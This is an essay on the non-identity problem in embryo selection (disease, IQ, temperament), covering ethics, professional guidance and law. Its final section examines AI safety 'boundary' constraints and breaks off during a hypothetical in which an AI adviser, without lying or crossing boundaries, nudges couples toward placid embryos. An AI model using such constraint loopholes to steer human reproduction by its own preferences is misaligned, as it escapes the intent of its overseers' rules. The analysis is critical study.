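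McMahan and Savulescu combine the two kinds of reason. They discuss deaf parents who choose an embryo that will be deaf because they want a deaf child, assuming for the sake of argument that deafness is a disadvantage. On that assumption, they consider the choice a "victimless wrong" that the law should allow. They think deafening a hearing baby would be much worse, because that baby would lose something. To support this distinction, they compare saving a 60-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a person who will live to 80 instead of a different person who will live to 60. Each choice adds twenty years, but most people think the reason to save the existing person is stronger.

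Savulescu had already turned this kind of reasoning into a principle for parents, which he called procreative beneficence (2001). Sparrow (2021) quotes it in full in *Human germline genome editing*. Under this principle, a couple who can choose among several possible children should pick the one whose life is likely to go best, as far as anyone can tell from what is known. If several are tied for best, the couple may pick any of those. Savulescu applied this to traits such as intelligence as well as to disease. He thinks couples have a reason to follow the principle, but that other considerations can outweigh it.

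Sparrow accuses defenders of the principle of inconsistency. They tell parents they ought to choose the best child, which sounds like a demand, but reassure the public that no law need enforce this because parents who ignore it harm nobody.

Sparrow also objects to what procreative beneficence recommends. How well a person's life goes depends on how others treat them. In a sexist, racist and homophobic society, he argues, the child with the best prospects would be white, male and straight, so parents who followed the principle would be adapting their children to injustice. The same argument applies to temperament. Where schools and employers reward compliance, a placid child can expect an easier life, so the principle would favor choosing one. Savulescu can answer that injustice also gives parents reasons against such choices, which may outweigh the principle, but those reasons would have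 to come from outside it.

### Suffering requires, happiness permits

Pummer tries to explain why Clare should wait while keeping the idea that moral reasons come from the standpoints of particular people. He distinguishes requiring reasons, which help to make an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which can only make it acceptable to act against a requiring reason. If a passer-by can save a stranger from a falling boulder only by losing both legs, the stranger's life gives her a requiring reason to do it, and the loss of her legs gives her a permitting reason not to.

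Suffering in a future person's life gives parents a requiring reason not to create them, because that person would exist to object to it. The happiness they would have gives no requiring reason to create them, since nobody exists to object if they are never created. But it does give a permitting reason, which makes it acceptable to have an ordinary child who will sometimes suffer.

In Pummer's basic case, a person can create Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, or Bobby, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, or nobody. If Bobby were not an option, Amy's happiness would make it permissible to create her. With Bobby available, her suffering is a reason to create him instead, and she would have no extra happiness to make choosing her permissible. Creating Amy is therefore wrong, although her life would be well worth living. Choosing the embryo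 with cystic fibrosis is wrong for the same reason, as long as the disease adds suffering and no extra happiness.

Pummer does not decide whether Amy has been wronged. If she has, premise 1 is false, because she is no worse off. If she has not, premise 5 is false, because creating her was still wrong.

A higher IQ is different if it mainly adds good things to a life. Pummer considers a choice between creating someone who would have 40 happy years and someone who would have 60, with no suffering in either life, and concludes that creating either person is permissible. Many people feel that it would be wrong to choose the shorter life, but he suspects that they are not really imagining someone who never has a dull or disappointing day.

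All actual lives contain some suffering, and for them he adds a principle. When one possible person would be happier than another, the extra happiness "silences" part of the reason that the happier person's suffering gives against creating them. He defends this with a case in which pressing a button would save an existing man from a broken toe and also create Amy. Pressing it seems obligatory, but it could not be if the reason against creating Amy kept its full strength.

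Suppose Amy would have 40 years of happiness, Bobby would have 60, and each would suffer for six months. Bobby's additional 20 years remove part of the reason against creating him, but the reason against creating Amy remains in full, so creating her is wrong. The same would be true for an embryo with a lower predicted IQ if a higher IQ made people happier without making them suffer more, though four points would probably make very little difference to happiness or suffering.

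Pummer leaves open how much suffering a year of happiness silences, and many verdicts depend on it. He imagines a vaccine that would lead to people living to 60 with nine months of suffering, instead of different people living to 40 with six months. There is a duty to invest in the vaccine only if the additional 20 years silence more than three months of suffering, which is between four and five days for each additional year.

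Temperament would be a closer call. Suppose the placid child would have 60 years of happiness and three months of suffering, and the livelier child 65 years of happiness and nine months of suffering. The parents would have a duty to choose the livelier child only if the five extra years of happiness silenced more than six months of suffering, or about 36 days per year. If a year of happiness silences ten days of suffering, the same theory requires the vaccine and gives the parents a stronger reason to choose the placid child. They could then choose the livelier child only if five more years of happiness were enough to permit it.

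### Accepting the conclusion

David Boonin (2014) accepts the argument, including premise 5, for lives worth living. In his view, it isn't wrong to choose the embryo with cystic fibrosis, provided that the choice harms nobody else. He attributes the feeling that it must be wrong to habit. When someone's life goes badly because of what another person did, the act has nearly always left them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and people find it hard to keep in mind that cases like this one are exceptions.

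The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have had the distinction clearly in mind since Parfit and still think such choices wrong. The Zika survey by Doolabh and colleagues gives this reply some support, since most respondents gave the distinction no weight just after reading about it. Boonin could say that reading about it once is not enough to break the habit.

His view is more attractive where the difference is small. It would be odd to accuse someone's parents of wrongdoing because one of them could have had a child with a cleverer or healthier partner. The view is least attractive in Kavka's case, where it implies that the couple who sold their child did nothing wrong unless the contract harmed somebody else.

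### The verdicts compared

The table shows what each position implies about the three choices, assuming that all the embryos would have lives worth living and ignoring effects on other people. Few of these philosophers discussed IQ or temperament in this form, so most entries in those columns are inferred from their principles.

| Position | Avoiding cystic fibrosis | Higher predicted IQ | Most placid temperament |
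|---|---|---|---|
| Boonin: accept the argument | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Harman: harm without loss | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Shiffrin: every birth imposes harm | Reason to do it; a healthy child still has some complaint | No clear reason for it | Some reason for it, if the child suffers less |
| Woodward and Velleman: rights | Required if the disease denies a child what all are owed | Optional | Optional, unless the child could not stand up for herself |
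| Kumar: duties to one's child | Required as reasonable care | Optional | Child may complain if the parents thought only of themselves |
| Hare: better for "our child" | Reason to do it | Reason to do it if it improves the child's life | Depends on which child's life would go better |
| Parfit's Q and procreative beneficence | Reason to do it | Reason to do it if it improves the child's life | Depends on which child's life would go better |
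| Pummer: suffering requires, happiness permits | Required | Required if it adds happiness and no suffering | Depends on how suffering weighs against happiness |

Every writer discussed here except Boonin finds some reason to avoid having a child with cystic fibrosis, whether the child's suffering, the parents' duties or the comparison with a better life. These reasons lead to the same conclusion only because the disease is plainly bad for the person who has it.

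Positions based on harm, rights or duties of care set a minimum, and a child of average ability is well above it. Hare, Parfit and Savulescu compare possible lives at every level of wellbeing, so every improvement counts, however well off the child would be anyway. Pummer is closer to them than his starting point suggests, because silencing lets additional happiness create a duty wherever there is some suffering, and there always is some. Anyone who thinks parents must avoid serious disease but need not choose the cleverest child has to defend a minimum and say where it lies.

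Selection for temperament exposes a different gap. Under most of the positions, only how well the child's life goes matters, and a contented child who seldom objects may do very well. Only the theories of rights and of parental duty allow a complaint, and only a narrow one. If a placid woman could still run her own life, and her parents honestly believed that calm people are happier, she would have no complaint under any position in the table except Shiffrin's, which gives everyone a complaint.

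### Editing instead of selecting

Gene editing seems to escape the non-identity argument because it appears to act on one future person, who is better off if the edit removes a disease and worse off if it causes one. *He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment and the non-identity problem* compares deleting an embryo's genes for hearing to cutting a baby's auditory nerves. To protect children from HIV, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the CCR5 gene in embryos that became twin girls, born in 2018. People without a working copy of the gene may be more vulnerable to West Nile virus and severe flu, so on this reasoning the twins could complain about the risk.

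Douglas and Devolder (2021), in *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit*, accept that an edit can leave identity unchanged. But they object that most parents would otherwise have discarded the affected embryo, and an edit benefits the child only if the parents would have transferred that embryo anyway. Parents are more likely to do that when the condition is minor, so, surprisingly, editing mostly benefits children who would have had only minor conditions.

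Sparrow argues that editing in practice involves selection. In early experiments, only some cells of an embryo took up the edit, so clinics would have to test for this and for unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA. They would therefore edit several embryos and transfer the best one. Editing eggs or sperm would not avoid selection, since clinics could check the result only in the embryos made from them. And if a couple decide to edit before they have any embryos, they will go through IVF at a particular time to do so, which brings together an egg and a sperm that would not otherwise have met. *Heritable human genome editing* agrees that a decision made before IVF settles who may be born.

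Sparrow allows one exception, which is editing stem cells and transferring the nucleus of one into an empty egg. The resulting embryos would all be genetically identical, so choosing between them might not change who is born, but no human has been born this way. Räsänen and Smajdor (2022), in *Epigenetics, harm and identity*, find his argument plausible up to a point but think he overlooks how epigenetics helps determine who somebody is.

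Sparrow argues that if editing made a particular child better off, parents who refused it would be harming that child. Enhancement would then be a duty of care like any other, and the state might have grounds to enforce it. He suspects this is one reason some bioethicists, once editing became feasible, began to doubt that it affects a particular person.

McMahan and Savulescu reply that a complaint does not depend on what the parents would otherwise have done. Suppose a couple edits several embryos to give them a genetic disorder and transfers the one with the most severe form. If another embryo had had a more severe form, they would have transferred that one instead. Their child can still say that she could have lived without the disorder and that they gave it to her. If adding the gene was worse for her, removing it in a similar case would be better for the child.

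This answer is convincing for harmful edits, because the embryo existed without the disorder and the parents could have transferred it as it was. Selection offers no such alternative, because a selected embryo was never going to have different genes. The answer is weaker for beneficial edits, where the comparison is with a sick child whom the parents would never have chosen to have. Bader (2024), in *Gene Editing vs. Genetic Selection*, argues that McMahan and Savulescu cannot hold both that reasons concerning particular people favour saving an existing person over creating a new one and that these reasons favour editing over selection. The reasons support only the first claim if they compare the options actually on offer, and only the second if they do not.

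On Pummer's view, a choice can be wrong even if it is worse for no one, so the question of identity matters less. *Embryo selection, gene editing, and the person-affecting principle* (2025) applies this view and concludes that editing may sometimes be preferable to selection even if the edited embryo becomes a different person, depending on the disorder and each child's expected happiness and suffering.

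Among the three choices, the difference between editing and selecting matters most where a selected child would have the least ground for complaint. If McMahan and Savulescu are right, parents who edited an embryo to lower its future IQ or make it placid would give their child a complaint, because the child could have developed from the same embryo unaltered. A child with the same temperament whose parents had picked the most placid of ten embryos could point to no such alternative. On Sparrow's account, the edited child would be in the same position as the selected child if the clinic had edited ten embryos and chosen one.

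## Which objections and rules do not need a wronged child?

A child whose parents picked the most placid of ten embryos may have no complaint, but other people might. Disabled people may take the choice as an insult, and couples who never wanted to screen may feel that they have to. Many such choices together could also make a society worse, even if each is harmless by itself. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the need to identify a victim by restricting what clinics may test embryos for.

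### Eugenics without the state

In his 2004 book *Liberal Eugenics*, the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar used that phrase for selection by parents instead of governments. He argued that earlier eugenicists went wrong by imposing one idea of a good human being on everyone. A liberal state would let parents choose by their own values and would intervene only if a choice threatened the child's wellbeing or freedom. Parents would make different choices, as they do with schools.

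Supporters of screening still argue along these lines. Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz (2026), in *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, quote the bioethicists Munday and Savulescu, who think parents should be free to adopt or reject the technology without government interference. Pelliccioni (2026), in *Against Designer-ish Babies*, describes an article in *The Economist* that praised screening because parents just want to give their children the best chance. (Pelliccioni disagrees, and writes for a group that also opposes destroying embryos.)

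Voluntary screening also involves none of the forced operations that wronged the victims of state programmes.

Some critics deny that force was the only thing wrong with eugenics. The science writer Philip Ball's *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’* (2026) is about a company that helps parents pick the embryo they find most acceptable. Cohn and colleagues report that writers disagree about whether the central wrong was coercion or the belief that some lives are worthier than others, a belief that parents can act on as easily as governments can.

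Delian Asparouhov, an investor in the screening company Nucleus, has said that choosing a spouse is also a form of eugenics. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) reply in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* that two adults choose each other, whereas an embryo has no part in the decision. But children conceived without a laboratory have no part in their conception either. The reply works best for people who believe, as Waters and colleagues do, that discarding an embryo wrongs someone, and everyone else needs a different objection.

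### A message about disabled people

According to the expressivist objection, selecting against embryos with a condition sends a negative message about the worth of people who live with it. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that such selection lets one trait stand in for a whole person. She distinguished couples who want no children, and so reject nobody in particular, from couples who want a child but not this one, because they let a single test result outweigh everything else the child might have been.

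The usual reply is that people can wish to avoid a condition without thinking less of those who have it. Pregnant women take folic acid to prevent spina bifida, and few people see this as an insult to those who have it. But folic acid, like Ruth's treatment, protects a child who will be born anyway, while embryo selection leads to a different child. Clare's decision to wait two months is a closer comparison because it also leads to a different child, and hardly anybody finds it insulting. If her decision sends no insulting message, then choosing which child is born doesn't send one in itself.

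Screening could add to stigma or cause disabled people emotional harm even if parents intend no disrespect, according to a review that Cohn and colleagues quote. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility specialists, fears that fewer people with a condition will mean less research money and fewer doctors who know how to treat it. Thalassaemia is some evidence against that fear, though it is only one disease and a treatable one. In the countries with the best programmes, patients live longer than they used to, although far fewer people are born with the disease.

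The message is weaker for polygenic disease. Every embryo has some genetic risk of diabetes, so choosing the one with the lowest risk doesn't divide people into two kinds. Trait selection is more likely to offend. Cohn and colleagues quote a warning by Turley and others that choosing embryos for skin colour or facial features could reinforce racist ideas of superiority, and a preference for high IQ scores could insult half the population.

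Unlike most of the objections here, this one has identifiable victims who are alive now. A per-person constraint could therefore cover it, provided that an insult counts as a wrong. But the constraint would then forbid only selection that people know about, because a clinic that chose embryos by the same criteria and told nobody would send no message.

### Pressure on parents

Once embryo screening is available, parents can come under pressure to use it. The subtitle of *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) accuses firms such as Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. In an American survey cited by Cohn and colleagues, about a third of respondents would consider IVF solely to screen their embryos. Fertile women who did this would face risks including bleeding, infection and overstimulated ovaries, and some doctors call this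 use of IVF malpractice.

Women bear most of the burden of screening. Denbow and Spira, who wrote the only feminist analysis among the papers Cohn and colleagues reviewed, argue that polygenic screening makes a woman responsible, through her own decisions, for the health of whole communities, even before she is pregnant. Couples can also find the results paralysing, because no embryo is likely to have a low risk of everything. A few couples have ended up transferring no embryos.

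Defenders of choice can answer that parents already face pressure over breastfeeding and schools, and that nobody would ban good schools for that reason. Better counselling would help, and a couple can always decline screening. But today nobody blames the parents of a child with diabetes for their choice of embryo. Once a cheap and reliable test exists, the child's grandparents, or the parents themselves, may well blame them for declining it. More accurate tests would strengthen this objection, because the blame would have some basis.

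### Advantages that cancel out

Some traits are useful mainly because other people lack them. A tall man may have an advantage in sport or in finding a partner, but only as long as most men are shorter. Economists call such advantages positional.

If a share u of births is screened and each screened child gains G in height, the average height of the generation rises by u × G, as with IQ. Screened children are then, on average, taller than the new average by G × (1 − u), and unscreened children are shorter than it by G × u. Waters and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate of 2.5 centimetres for G.

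| Share of births screened for height | Screened child against the average | Unscreened child against the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.48 cm taller | 0.03 cm shorter |
| 10% | 2.25 cm taller | 0.25 cm shorter |
| 50% | 1.25 cm taller | 1.25 cm shorter |
| 100% | No difference | Nobody unscreened |

In every row of the table, a couple who screen can expect a child 2.5 centimetres taller than if they did not, so each couple has a reason to screen whatever the others do. If they all screen, they all pay for IVF and no child gains a height advantage over the others. A couple who then stopped screening could expect a child 2.5 centimetres below average.

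Chris Gyngell and Thomas Douglas discuss this kind of trap in *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket* (2015). The supermarket is Robert Nozick's image of a market in which parents choose their children's genes with little state interference. Gyngell and Douglas argue that free choice of height, immunity and certain mental traits could leave everyone worse off, and consider whether this could justify state intervention.

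The objection applies to fewer traits than it may seem to. A child who avoids diabetes is better off however many other children avoid it too. Intelligence is a mixed case, because it can help someone win a job that another person would have got, but it can also help them build something everyone uses. Parents also pay tutors for advantages that partly cancel out, and few people want to ban tutoring. The objection is strongest against selection for height, which has little value beyond being taller than others and may be harmful, since taller people have somewhat higher rates of cancer.

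### Who can pay

Polygenic embryo selection is available only to people who can afford IVF and the test. Private schools are also open only to those who can pay, but the gains from embryo selection, unlike those from schooling, pass to later generations through genes.

How fast a gap would grow depends on whom the selected children marry. Suppose one group of families screens in every generation, and choosing the best of five embryos adds 3.9 IQ points, as in the earlier example. If their children always had children with one another, the group could gain up to 3.9 points per generation, or about 19 in five generations. If they always had children with outsiders, each generation would inherit only half of the previous generation's advantage before adding 3.9, so the advantage would grow from 3.9 to 5.9 to 6.8 points and never exceed 7.8.

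Cohn and colleagues report that some bioethicists foresee a permanent division into genetic "haves" and "have-nots". For that to happen, the same families would have to screen for decades and follow very strict marriage patterns. But a gap of 7.8 IQ points would be about half a standard deviation, and employers would notice it.

Health services could offer screening for free, although Cohn and colleagues think this unlikely while the benefit is so uncertain. Free screening would not immediately make access equal, because the scores work best for people of European ancestry. A ban would also be unequal, because rich couples can travel to a country without one.

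### Fewer kinds of people

If most parents prefer the same traits, rare kinds of people could become rarer. As with IQ, one round of screening would barely narrow the spread but would have more effect at the extremes. If every couple picked the most placid of five embryos, using a score that explained 10% of the variation in temperament, the average would move by only a quarter of a standard deviation, but the group that now makes up the least placid 2.3% of people would shrink to about 1.1%. Society might miss them, since they may be the people most willing to start necessary arguments.

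In *Great Minds Think Different* (2020), Jonathan Anomaly, Gyngell and Julian Savulescu distinguish between what is best for each child and what is good for everyone. They generally defer to parents, but they regard choices about personality and thinking styles as much more complicated than choices about single-gene traits. If laws are needed to prevent serious harm, they want a few simple rules that apply to everyone, without officials judging individual choices. Anomaly has since worked for Herasight. In a later paper, cited by Cohn and colleagues, he and his coauthors consider a loss of diversity unlikely at any realistic scale of use, which seems right for the next few decades.

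In *Imposing Genetic Diversity* (2015), Sparrow raised a more awkward problem with valuing diversity. He imagined a population with less genetic variation than ours and asked whether anyone should increase that variation at the expense of some people's wellbeing. If diversity is valuable enough to justify stopping parents from avoiding a disability, it seems valuable enough to justify creating more people with disabilities for everyone else's benefit. Few people who appeal to diversity would accept that. They could answer that preserving variety is different from creating it, but they would need to explain why, given that both affect only who is born.

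Embryo selection could also change the sex ratio. One paper in the review points out that schizophrenia, heart disease and type 2 diabetes are more common in men, so choosing the lowest-risk embryo could favour girls. A company could prevent this by comparing each embryo with others of its own sex. Software that ranks embryos by appearance may favour boys, so the two effects might partly offset each other.

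### Power over the next generation

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic selection and design in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He argued that adolescents can challenge their upbringing, for example by rejecting their parents' religion or refusing to practise the piano, but cannot challenge a decision someone made about their genes. People whose genes were chosen may therefore be unable to see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives, or as the equals of the people who designed them. He made an exception for preventing grave illnesses, where parents can safely assume that the child would have agreed.

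Part of this is a complaint on the child's behalf, which runs into the non-identity problem. The complaint is also less convincing for selection than for editing, because with selection, chance produces five combinations of genes and the parents pick one.

Another part of the objection concerns generations and does not depend on any one child's complaint. Habermas took up Hans Jonas's worry that genetic technology gives the living power over those who come after them. Waters and colleagues illustrate this by suggesting that parents in the 1950s might have selected for height and conformity, and parents in the 1980s for athletic or outgoing children. Their children would have kept those traits after tastes changed.

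Agar replies that parents have always shaped the next generation through language, schools and their choice of partner. Later generations can also reverse the choice. If they regret their grandparents' preference for tall children, they can select short ones or stop selecting.

This reply works for height but is weaker for temperament. People whose ancestors chose them for being contented and easy to manage would be less inclined to object or change course. The argument that many separate decisions are safer than one made by a government also has limits. Chinese parents who wanted sons decided separately too, and together they skewed the sex ratio of a generation.

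### If the tests were accurate, free and open to all

Cohn and colleagues searched three databases in September 2024 and found 399 papers. They excluded duplicates and papers without an ethical discussion of polygenic embryo screening, which left 54. They then counted how many raised each concern, whether or not the paper endorsed it. The last column of the table is an inference about what would happen if the tests improved.

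| Concern | Papers, out of 54 | With accurate, free tests for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain overall benefit | 44 | Would disappear |
| Consent and counselling | 41 | Smaller, though odds would still be hard to explain |
| Unequal access | 29 | Would mostly disappear |
| Screening for traits as well as disease | 25 | Would remain |
| Eugenics | 24 | Would remain for critics who object to ranking lives |
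| Psychological harm to parents or children | 24 | Would remain, with more grounds for blame |
| Stigma and discrimination | 22 | Would remain |
| Medical risks of extra IVF | 21 | Would grow if more fertile couples used IVF |
| Changes to the population | 10 | Would grow with uptake |

Better science and public money could remove the most common concerns. Few papers discuss changes to the population, which would matter most if screening worked and became widespread. Height races and Habermas's argument have no separate category. The search covered only papers in English. It also predates Herasight's public launch, so the balance of concerns may have shifted since.

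Waters and colleagues say that screening would be wrong even if it were flawless, because it turns the creation of a child into a consumer transaction. The bioethicist Tetsuya Ishii raises a similar worry about treating children as products. Ishii argues in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026) that better tests would make this more likely, since more parents would get the traits they chose. Whether that is bad depends on how parents treat the children afterwards, and nobody has good evidence on this yet.

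### What the professional bodies say

Professional bodies oppose polygenic embryo screening mainly because they doubt the evidence for it. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), an opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), concludes that clinics should not offer the screening and that researchers should do it only under the supervision of an ethics board. The committee doubts that the scores will hold for other ancestries or decades into the future. It also warns that a 35% relative reduction in the risk of type 1 diabetes is an absolute reduction of only 0.12 percentage points.

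The committee also mentions social harms. Parents may transfer their highest-ranked embryo first and come to think of younger siblings as second best. Couples who reject embryos with worse scores may end up with fewer children than they wanted, or none.

The committee says little in its opinion about choosing height or intelligence. It declares trait selection to be outside reproductive medicine and says that nobody should use the test for it, but doesn't explain why a fertile couple would be wrong to choose a taller child.

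ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for monogenic adult-onset conditions* (2024) accepts testing for single-gene diseases that begin in adulthood, including testing for mutations that only raise the risk, so ASRM does not object to selection as such. Ishii thinks the same reasoning could justify polygenic tests for late-onset disease. If polygenic scores became accurate enough, it is hard to see how ASRM could accept the single-gene tests and refuse the polygenic ones.

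In a statement approved in November 2023, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) called the usefulness of screening unproven and asked for long-term studies. It also criticised papers in favour of polygenic testing as cursory and focused on people's right to all the information about themselves. The European Society of Human Genetics had gone further in 2022 and called the practice unproven and unethical, according to BioNews, a newsletter from a British fertility charity. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology supports that position.

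Individual scientists are more divided, according to Porneso. Employees and shareholders of one screening company wrote to ACMG's journal that several studies had clearly demonstrated clinical usefulness. Those studies looked back at adults whose illnesses were already known.

### What the public accepts

Americans are more favourable to polygenic selection than their doctors are. Ishii summarises two nationally representative surveys in which most respondents approved of using it against diseases such as cancer, heart disease and diabetes. Fewer approved of selecting for traits, with about half accepting it for intelligence. Their most common worry was that parents would have false expectations of their children.

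Many people who approved of screening also had doubts about it. In one of the surveys, more than 90% of respondents were concerned that screening would promote eugenic thinking or practices. Most respondents also approved of screening for disease, so at least four in ten must have held both views.

People who have been through embryo testing can be warier. Patients at a Belgian clinic who had their embryos tested for inherited disorders feared a slide towards children "à la carte". They wanted doctors to decide which embryo to transfer, to spare parents the choice. That would take some pressure off couples, but it would give doctors a power that Agar wanted parents to have.

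### Rules about a practice

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits "eugenic practices, in particular those aiming at the selection of persons", and no victim has to come forward for the ban to apply. The ban probably does not cover a couple choosing between their own embryos. The official explanations that accompany the Charter describe organised programmes, such as sterilisation campaigns, forced pregnancy and compulsory ethnic marriage, and the Charter binds national governments only when they apply EU law.

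Article 14 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, forbids using assisted reproduction to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious hereditary disease linked to sex. It forbids this even though a boy whose parents chose him for being a boy has lost nothing. About thirty countries have ratified the convention, but Britain and Germany have not.

National laws are the main rules that do not depend on a wronged child. Ishii compared ten countries with large IVF sectors and found that nine limit what clinics may test for.

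| Country | Type of rule | Main permitted uses of embryo testing | Polygenic selection, in Ishii's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Law | Serious inherited conditions; embryos unlikely to survive; a tissue match for a sick sibling | Unlawful |
| Germany | Law | Serious genetic illness; abnormalities that lead to stillbirth or miscarriage | Probably not permitted |
| France | Law | Severe and incurable disease; a tissue match for a sick sibling | Probably not permitted |
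| Italy | Law | Severe genetic disease | Probably not permitted |
| China | National guidelines | Single-gene, chromosomal and sex-linked disease; congenital anomalies | Probably not permitted |
| Japan | Professional guidelines | Serious hereditary disease; abnormalities that cause failed transfers or miscarriage | Probably not permitted |
| Russia | Law and guidelines | Hereditary disease | Perhaps, for disease |
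| United States | None that binds | No limits | Allowed |

An opinion article in Live Science (2026) claims that Britain, Germany and France have all banned polygenic selection outright. According to Ishii's more careful reading, only Britain has explicitly banned it, while Germany and France have lists of permitted uses that do not seem to include it.

These lists can change. Germany and Italy once banned all genetic testing of embryos in order to protect the embryos. After public debate or court rulings, both allowed it for serious genetic disease, out of respect for private and family life. Ishii expects most countries to follow Britain for now, but thinks some may eventually permit polygenic tests for serious late-onset diseases that have no good treatment.

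The Japan Society of Obstetrics and Gynecology allows embryo testing for hereditary diseases that threaten life or severely impair it before adulthood, if they have no treatment or only highly invasive ones. It forbids choosing sex for non-medical reasons. These are a professional society's rules, not statutes, so its main sanction is expulsion. In 2004 it expelled a doctor in Kobe who had tested embryos without its approval. Japan's Supreme Court condemned the country's old sterilisation law in 2024, which makes Japan a poor example of the claim, cited by Cohn and colleagues, that fear of eugenics is less common outside the West.

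In the United States, no federal law limits which embryos parents may choose or why, and federal regulators have little control over the tests. Polygenic tests are normally laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs instead of selling as a kit. After Congress declined to pass a wider reform, the Food and Drug Administration tried in 2024 to regulate such tests as medical devices, as Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) recounts. A federal court then ruled that the agency has no authority over these tests, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the 2024 rule is no longer in force.

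The remaining protection is mostly against false advertising. An industry body recommended that Nucleus change its claims, but CBS News reported in December 2026 that the company still offered trait predictions.

### Britain's list and the way around it

British law is the clearest example of a rule that works without a victim. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended, prohibits embryo testing except for listed purposes. Thompson, chief executive of the fertility regulator, the HFEA, explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* why polygenic tests do not qualify. A clinic may test for a serious condition only where there is a "particular risk" of it, which usually means that the parents or their relatives are known carriers. Polygenic tests look for common diseases in families with no special risk.

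Julia Chain, who chairs the HFEA, gave a different reason in a speech reported by BioNews. She said polygenic testing estimates how likely a condition is instead of looking for its presence. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the HFEA allows testing for BRCA mutations, which greatly raise the risk of breast cancer but do not make it certain. Whether the family has a known risk is the better dividing line.

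A related rule forbids preferring an embryo known to have a serious abnormality over one not known to have it. Deaf parents who wanted a deaf child could therefore break the law by choosing a deaf embryo, even though that child could not otherwise have existed. McMahan and Savulescu think the law should permit this choice. Parliament made the rule without having to settle whether such choices harm anyone.

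To make a list like this, someone has to decide which conditions are serious enough to include, and the HFEA publishes the result. A person with a listed condition may find this official judgement more hurtful than a private decision by a couple they will never meet. Leaving every choice to parents would avoid the official judgement, but would also allow the selection that the list prevents.

Some patients are also getting around the list. British clinics may check embryos for abnormal numbers of chromosomes, and the newest versions of that test often read much of the genome. These patients ask for the data, send it to an American company for polygenic scores, and then ask their clinic to transfer a particular embryo. Thompson says British clinics may not act on such results, wherever the analysis took place, because their licences bar them from transferring an embryo that has undergone an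 unauthorised genetic test. He also argues that patients have no automatic right to the raw data.

A reply in BioNews disputes the second point. Data protection law generally gives people access to their own genetic data, and no British court has decided whether an embryo's genome counts as its parents' data. The reply also objects to Thompson using the weakness of the evidence as an argument about legality, since Britain allowed clinics to sell the chromosome test while the HFEA's advisers gave it their worst rating for effectiveness. It calls for Parliament to reconsider the 2008 rules. Thompson agrees that any change is a matter for Parliament, and Ilic (2026), in *Embryo testing*, was still asking in late November where the line should be.

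Until then, enforcement depends on what patients disclose. Cristina Hickman, the founder of a London fertility clinic, raised the problem with the HFEA. She doubts that a judge would let a clinic insist on embryo three when the patient wants embryo one. Couples do not have to give a reason for their choice, so a doctor may not know whether they liked the embryo's appearance or had paid an American company to predict its IQ.

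## What could an AI steering reproduction achieve if only existing people are protected?

The lists that limit embryo testing bind clinics, but not a chatbot that a couple consult at home before telling the clinic which embryo they want. The chatbot's behavior depends on the rules its designers give it, and some AI safety researchers have proposed rules that protect each existing person from intrusion. Because these are per-person constraints, the non-identity problem applies to them too.

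### Boundaries around people

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch defined a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) gives Critch's examples, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border. The idea appeals to safety researchers because an AI system could respect a person's boundary without working out what that person wants, just as it could leave a bacterium's membrane intact without knowing what is good for bacteria.

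In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin suggests that a statistical idea called a Markov blanket could make this precise. A person's blanket is everything through which the person and the world affect each other, mainly the senses and actions. Anyone who knew the full state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the person's inner state by studying the outside world:

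I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount you can learn about one thing from another. The quantity rises above zero if something influences the inside by another route, such as a brain implant. Lakin proposes using this quantity to measure intrusion.

The computer scientist David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, made boundaries part of a larger plan for safe AI, for which he had about £50 million from the British government by 2024. In January 2023 he said his favourite goal for a powerful system was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considered much less ambitious than teaching a machine human values. According to Lakin's compilation, a system with this goal could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably could not cure cancer, because a cancer grows inside a person's boundary.

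When a reader of Lakin's post asked about awkward cases, davidad answered that an act crosses a boundary if it makes the ordinary model of a person, as someone who perceives, decides and acts, less accurate than it would otherwise have been.

| Act | Does it cross a boundary, according to davidad? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not |
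| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably |
| Offering a bad trade that an advertisement has just primed someone to accept | Definitely not |
| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe |

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad agreed with Lakin that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety. A rule that permits starving people is incomplete, and he wanted to add a few positive goals, such as supplying food and clean water and keeping the air breathable. He also wanted a procedure for consent. Without one, an overzealous protector would stop a surgeon from performing an operation the patient had asked for.

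### An adviser that crosses no boundary

Suppose a company offers an AI adviser to couples choosing an embryo. The adviser never lies or violates an existing person's boundaries. It favours embryos that will probably grow into contented, easygoing people.

1. The adviser tells a couple that embryo three is likely to be the most contented of their five, and explains the evidence. This is ordinary speech, which crosses no boundary.
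2. The couple think it over and agree. They could have refused.
3. The clinic transfers embryo three. The other four embryos never become people, and they were not existing sentient beings.
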